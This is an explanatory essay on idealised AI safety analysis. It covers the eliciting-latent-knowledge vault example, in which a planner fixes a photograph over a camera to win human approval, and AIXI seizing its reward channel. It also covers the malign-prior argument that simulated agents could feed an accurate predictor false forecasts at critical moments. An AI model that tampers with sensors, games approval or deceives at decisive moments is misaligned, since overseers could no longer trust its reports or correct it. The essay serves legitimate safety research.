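Several AI safety arguments start by assuming that a system has a Solomonoff predictor or a reflective oracle, although nobody can build either. This assumption is a way to find the failures that would remain even if a system predicted its observations as well as any method could. Other failures come from poor prediction and should become rarer as prediction improves.

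### Unbounded analysis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this approach *unbounded analysis*, which means working out what a program would do if it had more computing power than any physical computer could provide. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must have a person hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not dictate the next move, and the opponent is free to choose as well.

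In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would follow every possible line of play to its end, then work backwards from the final positions, choosing the best result on its own turns and assuming the worst on its opponent's. No computer can finish this search, and Deep Blue needed several further ideas to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. But Shannon had established what a chess program needs to compute, which Poe did not know and could not have learned by adding more gears to a machine.

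Before trusting a very capable system, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, want to know exactly what problem it should solve and why its practical shortcuts would solve that problem. Nobody can study the shortcuts until the system exists, but work on the problem can start earlier. In chess, for example, a program that counts pieces is estimating the result that a full search of the possible moves would give. Without the idea of the full search, it is hard to say what would make the count a good or bad estimate.

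*MIRI's Approach* (2015), by Nate Soares, applies the method to a deliberately simple goal, which is to make as much diamond as possible using a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter. We would know what to do if the goal were instead to score well on questions posed by a box. The computer could run a bounded form of AIXI with the score as its reward. The box would have to be indestructible, because otherwise the best plan would very likely be to open it and change the scoring.

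The same approach fails for diamond because AIXI's hypotheses only output future observations. Nothing in them is labelled as a carbon atom, so the computer cannot count the diamonds in the futures it predicts. Any labels would also have to still apply when the computer changes its model of physics, for example from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification, and more computing power does not solve it.

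Yudkowsky gives two other reasons to start from the ideal. First, once Hutter had fully specified AIXI, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its reward channel, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Second, more capable systems may be less idiosyncratic. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, while modern ones, to a human observer, just make good moves. If AI systems generally lose their quirks this way, an ideal model will describe later systems better than early ones.

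The method can also go wrong if a researcher assumes away the difficulty under study or hides it in an undefined term. Suppose the question is how an agent could safely build a successor more capable than itself. If the researcher assumes that the agent can simulate its successor exactly, the agent has to be larger than the successor, which rules out the case of interest. As an example of the second mistake, AIXI does not account for actions that damage its own hardware, such as dropping an anvil on itself, and adding a term for "the value of all such effects" does not help unless someone can say how to compute it. Yudkowsky's warning sign for both mistakes is a paper that was very easy to write.

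A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* objects that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is a great help in thinking about safety. The reply is that a working computer makes it much easier to write a chess program, but Shannon's solution was still a great advance on Poe. That is true, but chess is a favourable case because Poe already knew what checkmate was, whereas there is no agreed definition of success for a safe AI system. Capable prototypes also exist now, so a lack of anything to experiment with can no longer justify unbounded analysis.

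### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains a thought experiment that is the clearest example of a failure that perfect prediction would not prevent. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted footage instead. The system learns to predict their judgements and searches for actions whose footage they would approve.

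Some actions make the footage look good without protecting the diamond. Suppose that guarding it honestly gives a 97% chance of footage showing a diamond, because a thief might get through, while fixing a photograph in front of the lens gives a 99.9% chance. A perfect predictor gets both figures right, so a planner that maximises the chance of good footage chooses the photograph. A poor predictor might have missed that option. The forecasts are accurate about the footage, but we care about the diamond. Log loss doesn't measure whether the diamond is safe, because it depends only on the footage.

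More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would prefer to ask the predictor what is happening. If it correctly forecasts the footage after someone tampers with the camera, its internal calculations presumably represent the tampering. So they consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the model that reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

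People can only supply training answers for cases they understand, and at least two reporters would get all of those cases right. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in space, this reporter finds the position that contains the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would mislead the person, which is when the answer matters. If the training answers contain any human mistakes, the human simulator fits those answers better.

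Christiano and colleagues work through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any coherent situation where it fails, however unlikely. They do not show that training would produce the human simulator. In their main test case, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Real models are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that an honest reporter should at least work in such a simple case, and that mess is unlikely to make honesty easier. These tests set a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary training would go wrong.

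The vault problem also applies to Solomonoff induction. It forecasts the next observation by taking a weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts, and nobody needs to know what any hypothesis represents. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, concludes that building a strong predictor is easier than understanding how it divides up the world. Access to the programs would not be enough either, because Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Particular programs may still be readable, so the theorem does not rule out a predictor designed for inspection.

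Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then turned to a narrower task. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* seeks to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it predicts tampering or a fake. It proposes looking for predictions that come about through an unusual mechanism. Such a detector would not need to translate everything the predictor represents, but it would still need to tell a harmless novelty from a dangerous one.

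The research group EleutherAI took up the problem for trained models. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, written a few years after the original report, says there is still no surefire way to find out what such models believe. It adds that the most common approach is some version of asking the model, which is where the human simulator causes trouble. The later work has made the problem more specific and applied it to real networks, but neither ARC's narrower task nor EleutherAI's account solves it in general.

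### What follows from a failure or a success

The vault example supports the conclusion that better prediction will never fix a proposal that fails with an ideal predictor. The failure depends only on accurate forecasts of the footage, so any other predictor with equally accurate forecasts would lead the planner to the same photograph. Fixing it requires some other change, such as a different objective or a predictor that people can inspect.

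But a safety proposal may fail because of some other feature of the ideal predictor. Solomonoff induction gives no weight to most worlds that contain a predictor like itself, so a proposal that failed only for that reason might work with a reflective predictor. The malign prior argument, which concerns hypotheses containing agents who manipulate forecasts, depends on both accuracy and how the universal prior distributes its weight. A critic therefore has to show which feature of the predictor causes the failure.

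Success with an ideal predictor is weaker evidence, because small errors can do great damage when a planner searches through the forecasts. Suppose there are five good plans and 10,000 bad ones, and the predictor approves every good plan and one in a thousand bad ones. It approves about 15 plans, ten of which are bad. Although the predictor judges about 99.9% of the plans correctly, a planner that picks at random from the approved ones chooses a bad plan two times in three, which would never happen with a perfect predictor.

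A failure that requires superhuman prediction may never occur in a weaker system. A planner that can only think of crude tampering will produce footage that looks wrong, and people will reject it. The vault example therefore does not show when the danger begins, or whether a given real system has reached that point. A good record with weak systems does not show much either, because people would catch crude tampering until the system found a method they could not detect.

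Some related failures appear even in very weak systems. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. The search had no model of the world, so a system does not need to be an ideal predictor to exploit something its designers overlooked. Concealing the exploit from careful observers probably requires much more capability than the search had.

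### Robustness to scale

Since nobody knows exactly how good a future system's predictor will be, a design should stay safe if the predictor becomes much better or turns out somewhat worse. Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* describes three requirements. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to get around its restrictions. It is robust to scaling down if it at least fails gracefully when the system is less capable than the designers assumed. It is robust to relative scale if it does not depend on two parts of the system being equally capable. For example, if one part proposes plans and another checks them, a much stronger proposer may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

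Garrabrant illustrates scaling down with a system that uses a strong predictor to model people and takes only actions that the predicted people would approve. Every action has that approval if the predictions are perfect, but errors can multiply when the system stacks many imperfectly predicted people together, with each relying on the last. The system could then end up pursuing a goal that nobody chose. If each prediction has an independent 99% chance of being right, all the predictions in a chain of 100 are right only about 37% of the time.

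One commenter on the post worries less about scaling down, because developers can test whether a component is well above the level at which the system would fail. Such tests are reliable only if they resemble later use, which they would not in Solomonoff's example of a switch from algebra to linguistics. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a change of mind on this point. Its author had long accepted the need for robustness to scaling up but had seen little value in robustness to scaling down, and came to think it more important.

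Robustness can be defined precisely as a guarantee that holds whatever an adversary with limited power to cause errors does. Bayesian methods more often guarantee good results on average. Solomonoff induction has both kinds of guarantee, since its log-loss bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence and its squared-error bound holds on average. Neither bound ensures that the diamond is safe, because both concern the predictor's observations.

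Quantilization is a way of choosing actions that gives a guarantee of the adversarial type. The system starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, ranks them by predicted value, and picks at random from the top 1%. This makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. If one ordinary plan in a million involves dangerous tampering, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most one in 10,000, however wrong the ranking is.

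That limit stays the same whether the predictor gets better or worse, as robustness to scale requires. However, the system gives up the best plans, and the guarantee is only as good as the starting distribution. The risk also accumulates, up to 1% over 100 such choices. If powerful optimisers are easy to build, an ordinary plan might be to build one, and the guarantee would not limit what that optimiser did.

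Garrabrant accepts that people may have to depend on systems that are not robust at every scale, provided they know this and avoid pushing those systems too far. But he thinks large differences in capability could appear quickly, so he is very wary of proposals that work only at one level of capability.

### Which results transfer to real systems

The most recent defence of the idealised approach is *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* (Wyeth, 2026). It argues that AIXI research makes roughly the right assumptions about how much access people will have to a powerful system's internals. Some safety research treats the human as a basic part of the system's world, or assumes that people can read the system's concepts, but nothing in AIXI's hypotheses is labelled as a human or a diamond. AIXI does expose its forecasts, and a safety proposal can use them without anyone having to understand how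 the predictor reached them.

Wyeth thinks this picture has turned out fairly accurate. After its initial training, a language model is close to a black box that outputs probabilities, and later training uses rewards. Wyeth also thinks interpretability tools miss much of what happens inside the network. The main mismatch is in planning, because AIXI searches explicitly through possible actions, while a network trained on rewards acts without exposing any such search. Wyeth accepts that AIXI theory may therefore overestimate the access people will have.

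In the discussion below the essay, Wyeth says that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, at best, so the results that might carry over are those that survive changes by constant factors. Conclusions about which goal an agent will learn can fail this test, because they can depend on the choice of universal machine. Suppose two possible goals fit all the feedback an agent has received, and the right one has a program 10 bits shorter. The right goal then gets about 1,024 times as much prior weight. A different machine might shift the comparison by 20 bits, so that the wrong goal gets about 1,024 times as much instead. More feedback will not help if both goals continue to fit it. A bound on total prediction error, by contrast, is finite on either machine.

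Wyeth concludes that constant factors would probably spoil an attempt to give a system exactly the right values. The more promising target is a system that does limited damage while it keeps asking people to clarify its goals, because later corrections can then make up for a poor start. This narrows what idealised theory can offer. A constant factor can also allow many errors before the corrections take effect, and one of them might be irreversible.

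Another commenter objects that AIXI's goal is built in, so the theory cannot explain how a trained system might acquire a different one. Wyeth answers that a misleading hypothesis with too much prior weight could give AIXI false beliefs about what produces reward, and that it might then behave much as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. Wyeth also suspects, but is unsure, that a network which generalises well enough to be dangerous may also generalise in pursuing reward.

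AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth and colleagues announced in July 2026, plans to test such connections. Its researchers will analyse risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then try the most promising safeguards on agents built from language models. They believe agents that keep learning from rewards over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more capable, though they say this claim needs more rigour.

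A commenter on the announcement accepts that theorists can define a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to expect ordinary AI development to follow it. Developers use rewards to bring out the behaviour they want, and they choose training methods partly because rewards work for this. They have good reason to avoid methods that produce agents indifferent to what the rewards were meant to encourage. After initial training on large amounts of data, current methods mostly reward short, separate tasks that people can judge. The objection weakens any forecast that real systems will fail as AIXI does, but it does not affect the vault argument, which assumes only a good predictor and a planner that searches for approval.

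### Progress on idealised problems

Researchers at MIRI have also tried starting from machine learning. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight research areas for making advanced machine learning systems safe. Jessica Taylor, who had led the work, explained in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017) that progress had been slow. She had developed some concrete ideas about how a system could identify ambiguities in its training data, but they now looked like a dead end. She and her colleagues understood other problems slightly better than before, but still only vaguely.

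Work on idealised problems had gone better than work on machine learning problems. Taylor points to reflective oracles and to logical inductors, which are predictors that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Both had helped with reasoning about unfinished computations and with decision theory. She thinks researchers had chosen the idealised problems because they strongly suspected that a solution existed and could recognise a good one. They had chosen the machine learning problems, some of which had no clear mathematical statement, because those problems were important and seemed plausibly solvable.

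The comparison is informative but unfair. Taylor says that she prefers theory and mostly did other things while officially leading the machine learning project. She also notes that the project's problems came closer to the whole task of making AI safe, including specifying goals about the world, so they exposed more of the difficulty. Progress on idealised problems may have been faster partly because those problems leave so much out.

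Taylor also came to believe that several essential safety problems are philosophically as well as mathematically hard, meaning that formalising current ideas about them would fail because the ideas are confused. One of her examples is benign induction, the problem of getting trustworthy forecasts from a predictor some of whose hypotheses may predict well for a long time and then mislead at a critical moment. After long thought, she found it hard to imagine even what the premises or conclusion of a satisfying proof would be. Unlike the vault problem, benign induction concerns the forecasts themselves, so it challenges the assumption that an ideal predictor is a safe component to start from.

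## The argument that an ideal predictor would be manipulated

The main reason to doubt that Solomonoff induction is benign is the malign prior argument, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out in a 2016 essay. It concludes that hypotheses containing agents who shape predictions for their own ends would come to hold much of the weight in the universal prior. Such a hypothesis would predict very well for as long as that suited the agents, and then predict something false. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) contains an early form of the worry. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) adds examples and rough numbers, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten essays on the argument and its variants.

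### A message from a sealed room

Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people could use a Solomonoff predictor to answer a hard question, such as how to design a safe AI system. A person goes into a sealed room and thinks about the question for a year. At the start of that year, the users give the predictor a long record from a sensor and have it predict the next bits. Those bits will be the person's answer, which the users enter into the predictor as data when the year is over. The users can therefore read the answer a year before the person writes it.

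Suppose the forecasts were accurate throughout the sensor record but are false for the answer. The users might read a persuasive design for a system that serves someone else. Taylor describes the harm as a manipulative message that lets its senders take over the users' system. Xu thinks manipulators would particularly want to influence which program people write and run next, because they could get people to write them into existence. The users will discover that the answer was false when they see the true one after a year, but by then they may have built the system.

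Unlike the people in the vault example, these users ask for exactly what they want, but they get a false answer.

### Five premises

Christiano's essay and Xu's restatement rely on roughly the same five premises.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. The universal prior depends on a program's length and ignores its running time, so a program that runs for trillions of years pays no penalty. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers have written it in as little as 6 bytes, depending on the language.

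2. Some of these universes come to contain agents with goals. Evolution is a simple process that could start in many kinds of universe, and agents with almost any goal benefit from gaining resources, so they tend to spread. The program contains no description of them, because they arise as it runs.

3. Some of the agents work out that their behaviour affects forecasts made with a universal prior. They discover that their own physics has a short program, which implies that their universe carries noticeable weight in such a prior. By simulating other civilisations, they can learn who would consult one and for which decisions.

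4. The agents can control a simple way of reading bits out of their universe. To output data, a program needs a rule for reading the simulation as well as the physics. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. Anyone who can move iron to the Moon controls that program's output. This rule is too complicated to carry much weight, so the agents would look for the simplest rules they could control, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals, and could write to many such channels at once.

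5. The agents forecast accurately until a decision that matters to them, and then falsely. A hypothesis that makes a bad forecast loses weight, so an early lie would waste their influence. Christiano suspected that some would forecast accurately for ever but that most would have an agenda.

If all five hold and the programs containing these agents are short enough, the agents largely determine the forecast when someone uses the universal prior for an important decision.

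A hypothesis that is right for a long time and then wrong need not be more complicated than one that is always right. It would be if the program had to store a false prediction and the time to make it, but the programs in the argument contain neither. As Xu points out, the agents devise the plan themselves while the program runs, so deception adds nothing to the program's length.

### How agents inside a program affect a forecast

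In this argument, the forecast is a weighted sum over programs. If a heavily weighted program simulates agents who write a 1 in the place that the program reads, that program adds to the forecast probability of a 1. The agents affect the forecast only because an ideal predictor computes what they would do, and no signal passes between universes.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a closely related attack. A distant superintelligence simulates many copies of an AI system, so the system's best explanation of its sensor data is that it is one of the copies. The superintelligence can then change which facts about its surroundings the system considers most likely, such as who its programmers are and what they want. The article emphasises that the immediate cause of the harm is the system's own model of the superintelligence. It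 credits the idea to Christiano and a less general version to Rolf Nelson.

The agents never find out whether their messages had any effect. Christiano accepts this and supposes that they act on reasoning alone, and that the effort is a small side project for a very old and very large civilisation.

Xu uses an analogy from programming to explain why the shortest program for our data could work by simulating somebody else's universe. He describes a version of the language Python in which every letter of a command has to appear ten times. The `exec` command runs any text in quotation marks as an ordinary Python program, and that text needs no repetition. A 1,000-letter program would take 10,000 letters to write directly but only about 1,040 with `exec`, so almost every short program in the new language would run ordinary Python inside it. If the new language had a security feature that Python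 lacked, those programs would bypass it.

### The accounting in bits

Xu considers several programs that could predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and finds the keyboard. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types. The program that simulates only the room may not be the shortest, because it would have to describe a human brain in detail, whereas the starting conditions of the universe may be very simple.

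A program that simulates our universe directly still has to specify where to look. "Read this camera" is a short instruction in English but a long one in terms of physics, because the program must pick out one planet, one device on it and the moment when recording starts, and specify how the device encodes what it records. Christiano argues that these details account for most of the program's length. The bits on a hard drive are a pattern of magnetisation in a moving object that nobody designed to be easy to describe in terms of fundamental physics. Agents who know their own physics can choose a channel because it is easy to describe in those terms. They might write to a single location at regular intervals, after a starting signal that never occurs naturally.

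However, the agents' program also needs bits to specify their universe and their channel. The agents must also decide to do this, and imitate our sensor rather than one of the many others they might want to influence. If they choose our sensor with probability $q$, that choice adds $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The figures in this table are invented.

| Cost in bits (invented) | Direct program | Manipulated program |
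|---|---|---|
| Our physics and starting conditions | 300 | |
| Reading this camera | 700 | |
| The agents' physics and starting conditions | | 100 |
| Reading a channel they control | | 50 |
| The agents act, with probability 1% | | 7 |
| They choose our universe and this camera | | 823 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 |

Suppose that both programs have reproduced the camera's record perfectly so far. Neither has lost any weight, so their relative weights are still those they started with. If the manipulated program is $d$ bits shorter,

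$$\frac{\text{weight of the manipulated program}}{\text{weight of the direct program}} = 2^{d}.$$

Here $d$ is 20, so the odds are about a million to one in favour of the next forecast being whatever the agents want. But if the agents' channel took 90 bits to specify instead of 50, the manipulated program would be 20 bits longer than the direct one, and the odds would be about a million to one against. Nobody can estimate any entry in such a table to within 40 bits, so the argument shows how manipulated hypotheses could outweigh direct ones, but not whether they would.

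The 7 bits in the table are Christiano's figure. Imitating other people's sensors takes resources that the agents could use for other things, so they might decide at random and go ahead only 1% of the time. That divides both their expected use of resources and the weight of the hypothesis in which they act by 100. The reduction in weight is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Going ahead one time in a thousand would reduce the weight by about 10 bits.

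A lower weight may reduce influence only slightly. Suppose that agents who always acted would outweigh the direct program by 1,000 to 1, giving them 99.9% of the weight. If they acted half the time, the odds would be 500 to 1 and their share 99.8%. If they acted only 1% of the time, the odds would be 10 to 1 and their share about 91%.

Manipulators can also win by making many copies of the users' world. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a version of this argument that Wei Dai gave in reply to one of Wyeth's earlier essays. In this version, a civilisation physically rebuilds the users' world a trillion times, with hidden nanobots that can alter events at crucial moments. The rebuilding needs no description of its own, because it follows from that civilisation's physics and starting conditions. If a copy therefore takes about as many bits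 to specify as the original, the copies together have a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. After altering events in one copy, the civilisation can reset it to match the users' world, where nothing strange has happened, so the users' growing record of normal observations does not reduce the copies' weight relative to the original.

### The anthropic update

In the invented table, the direct program uses 1,000 bits to pick out the camera's data, while the agents use 823. The agents need this 177-bit reduction to offset the 157 bits that their universe, their channel and their 1% chance of acting add. Christiano calls the source of the reduction the anthropic update.

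The agents' output can affect another universe only if someone there is consulting a universal prior, so they can assume this and ignore every sequence that does not feed such a predictor. Wyeth explains that the universal prior's hypotheses, by contrast, are about where a sequence comes from, and nothing in the prior favours sequences that reach a predictor. Under the prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust, although in practice they always come from somewhere with people and computers. The direct program needs extra bits to encode that fact, whereas the agents can assume it without any.

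Restricting attention to a fraction $f$ of the possibilities saves $\log_2(1/f)$ bits. For example, if one place in a quadrillion held a sensor that guided an important decision, ignoring all the other places would save about 50 bits.

Xu estimates two parts of the saving. The first comes from the choice of universal machine. A universe that is simple on one machine may be very complicated on another, so the agents can ignore everyone whose version of the prior gives the agents little weight. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, which saves 20 to 30 bits. The second comes from ignoring unimportant decisions. If one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, this saves another 10 bits.

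These savings are consistent with the theorems about Solomonoff induction. The agents cannot forecast better than the universal prior on every possible sequence, but they only need to do well on the sequences that reach important decision-makers, even if they predict dust clouds badly.

Christiano states this argument more mathematically. Let $Q$ be the distribution of sequences that people feed to universal priors when making important decisions, weighted by how much each decision matters. No forecaster has a lower expected log loss on sequences drawn from $Q$ than $Q$ itself, because KL divergence is never negative. Agents who output samples from $Q$ will therefore, on average, gain weight relative to any rival as the data come in. This holds only on average, and a particular camera might have an unusually short direct description.

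A program without agents could make the same update. It would simulate many universes, search them for predictors that guide important decisions, and output the data those predictors receive. It would have no motive to lie. Christiano expects such a program to be longer than one that contains agents, because it would have to define a universal prior and an important decision explicitly, whereas agents can learn about both as their universe runs. Critics dispute this comparison of lengths.

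Published estimates of how many bits the agents require differ widely. Christiano thinks that, setting aside trivially simple sequences, the agents' initial share of the weight may well exceed one in a million or one in a billion. That corresponds to at most 20 to 30 bits, which the savings Xu estimates would offset. But Xu's own estimate of the bits required is much higher. Xu allows about 6 bytes for the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the channel, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes for a starting pattern are a guess, based partly on small patterns that grow without limit or copy themselves, and nobody knows whether a pattern that small could lead to intelligent life.

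If specifying the agents takes 128 bits or more, they would need to save far more than 40 bits. Xu argues that they do, because by the time we use a universal prior for an important decision, our observations will show that we are using one and which version it is. Xu estimates this information at a megabyte or more, far more than the bits needed to specify the agents. However, a megabyte of raw data can have a very small Kolmogorov complexity, so its size is weak evidence of how many bits the agents save. That number depends on how much of the prior's weight lies on sequences that reach important predictors, and no one has a good estimate of that.

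### Why the error bound leaves room for it

Solomonoff's error bound does not rule out a manipulated forecast. In the invented example, the direct program is 1,000 bits long and always right, so the mixture's total log loss cannot exceed 1,000 bits. Just before the false forecast, the manipulated program outweighs the direct one by about a million to one. The mixture therefore gives the true bit a probability of about one in a million, which is a loss of 20 bits, or 2% of the bound. The corresponding bound on total squared error is 347, and the false forecast adds about 1.

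The bound could not have excluded this false forecast, whatever the lengths of the two programs. The mixture may lose up to 980 bits while it learns to rely on the manipulated program, and the false forecast then adds about 20 bits. In general, the first loss is at most the length of the manipulated program, and the second is roughly that program's advantage $d$. Their sum is at most about the length of the direct program, which is the total loss the theorem allows.

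A long false message adds no more to the predictor's total error than a single false bit. Suppose the users in the sealed-room example read a forecast of 10,000 bits, all written by the manipulators. The theorem applies to the forecast of each bit given the true bits before it. When the person's real answer arrives a year later, the first bit that differs from the message eliminates the manipulated program, and the direct program can then supply the remaining forecasts. The message therefore adds only one large error to the total, although the users have already read all of it. The bound would permit up to 1,000 such errors.

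The same disagreement arose in the comments on Wyeth's essay. One commenter argued from the error bounds that such a predictor would behave sanely. Another replied that goal-directed hypotheses also have very low average error, so they stay well within the bound and can choose when to be wrong. They could also lie about the results of actions that nobody is likely to take. If a false forecast persuades people not to try a good plan, no data will contradict it, so the lie adds nothing to the error that the bound limits.

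Christiano distinguishes a mild form of the problem from a severe one in a comment on Arbital's page. In the severe form, a system predicts with near certainty that it is in a simulation and may make tens of thousands of errors as a result. He regards this as a failure of learning, because a system that has wrongly predicted a simulation a hundred times should stop predicting one. In the mild form, the system makes only a few errors, and people can limit the total damage by correcting each one. But that works only if a few errors cannot do serious harm, which Christiano calls "a very hard constraint". The same error could occur in every prediction system at once and last until a person intervened.

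## Replies to the manipulation argument and attempts at repair

The error bound permits a false forecast at a critical moment, so critics of the malign prior argument have mostly attacked its premises. They doubt that the agents could control what their universe outputs, or that they would have the resources to work out whom to deceive. Other researchers accept the danger and have tried to design a predictor without it.

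### The cost of a hidden agenda

A simple reply is that adding an agenda to a hypothesis makes it longer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that makes Bayesian predictions from causal theories of the world. It replies to Christiano that 10 extra bits of instructions for an agent would divide a theory's prior weight by 1,024, and that an elaborate agent would need many more than 10. Changing a theory to serve an agent's goals would also tend to worsen its predictions, which would lower its weight further.

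Neither penalty applies to the agents in Christiano's argument, who emerge as a short program runs and predict well until they choose not to. The reply is stronger for Scientist AI itself, whose theories consist of variables with a few direct causes each. If such theories are too small to simulate a universe, an agent has to be described explicitly, which adds bits to the theory. But a predictor restricted in this way loses the guarantee that comes from including every program.

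### Control of the output

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, challenged the premise that agents can control a simple output channel, and debated it at length with Christiano. Cohen pictures a universe as a pattern on a computer's work tapes. The computer also writes to a separate output tape but never reads it, so nothing written there affects the universe. The agents therefore get no direct evidence of what their universe outputs, however long they study physics. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0.

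Cohen argues that intelligence cannot make up for this ignorance. If the agents can only guess the output rule, the logarithm of their chance of guessing right is on average at most minus the entropy of their uncertainty. In Cohen's example, the machine can be in 80 situations, and in each it writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. That allows $3^{80}$ equally likely rules, an entropy of about 127 bits, so a guess at the whole rule has about a 1 in $2^{127}$ chance of being right.

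Christiano replied that the direct program also needs an output rule, which adds to its length. The agents can ignore every rule they cannot influence and write to many of the others at once, for example through collisions of unprecedented energy, star-sized clumps of matter or a quadrillion cameras. He challenged Cohen to describe any rule for outputting a camera's data for which Christiano could not find a simpler rule that an advanced civilisation could control.

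The symmetry between 0 and 1 weakens the manipulation argument less than it first appears to. Suppose the camera's record is $x$, and the agents want the predictor to expect a 1 next. They send out $x$ followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. If their universe's output rule assigns the frequencies to bits the other way round, every bit is reversed. The output then disagrees with the camera's record from the first bit, so the hypothesis is eliminated without raising the forecast probability of a 0. The agents lose half their weight, or one bit, and the direct program loses the same amount because the symmetry applies to it too.

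Cohen accepted that the agents are not completely ignorant, because a universe's output is probably simple to describe in terms of that universe. Writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere therefore makes that string more likely to appear in the output, but Cohen expected this control to be slight and imprecise. Cohen also objected that most simple universes would begin their output long before life evolved, when nobody could shape it. Christiano answered that the direct program has to wait for somebody to build the camera, and that the agents can likewise use a rule that starts late.

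Cohen then compared the agents with the program that makes the anthropic update without them, rather than with the program that reads our camera. Picking out our camera's data from all the sequences that guide important decisions takes the same number of bits in both cases, so those bits cancel. Cohen estimated the other terms in the comparison and gave a range for where each estimate might move after an hour's thought.

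| | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| Their universe's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie at a critical moment | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the manipulated program | 96 | |
| Program that makes the update without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

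On these figures the harmless program has $2^{66}$ times as much weight. Cohen later reduced the 40 to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits. Christiano thinks the comparison should use a shorter manipulated program that scans many worlds for the sort of conspicuous pattern a civilisation would build as a beacon. Cohen agreed that this program would save many bits compared with the first three rows, and his very preliminary guess was that it would be within 8 to 15 bits of a program that scans for important decisions.

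The next two rows add 20 bits, which assumes that one civilisation in a million would attempt the manipulation. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also thinks a scan for beacons would avoid much of this penalty, because it would mostly find civilisations that had already decided to build one. Cohen adds five bits for lying, in the belief that most of these civilisations would want to keep their output accurate for fear that whoever was running their world would stop if the output was wrong. Christiano considers that fear mistaken, because a user of the universal prior might only be reasoning about their world, with nobody running it.

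Cohen has shown that their ignorance puts the agents at a disadvantage, and has identified a harmless program that they have to beat. Christiano has shown that the ignorance does not by itself favour the camera. Neither has shown which of the two scanning programs is shorter. The agents control nearly every important prediction if the manipulated program is much shorter, and almost none if it is much longer.

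Christiano's main doubt about his own argument is whether the agents would have enough reason to act. They gain influence only if someone reasoning about the prior correctly predicts what they would do. If few civilisations find that a good enough reason, their combined weight shrinks, and if none do, the argument fails.

### Whether the agents could understand the predictor

The argument also requires the agents to find out who uses a universal prior and for what. But the universal prior is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe cannot compute it or simulate anyone who does. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks how they could then work out what their messages would achieve.

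The agents could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but nostalgebraist objects that the approximation would have to run many programs, including the one that contains the agents. The agents would therefore be simulating a copy of themselves, and the copy would run much more slowly than they do. By the time the copy reached the moment when somebody reads its output, that moment would be long past for the agents, and they could no longer change what they wrote.

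The other obstacle is that people who need answers would choose an approximation that favours fast programs. It would give very little weight to a program that simulates a whole universe to produce a few bits. The agents could understand such a practical predictor, but they could influence only the exact prior, which they could not understand.

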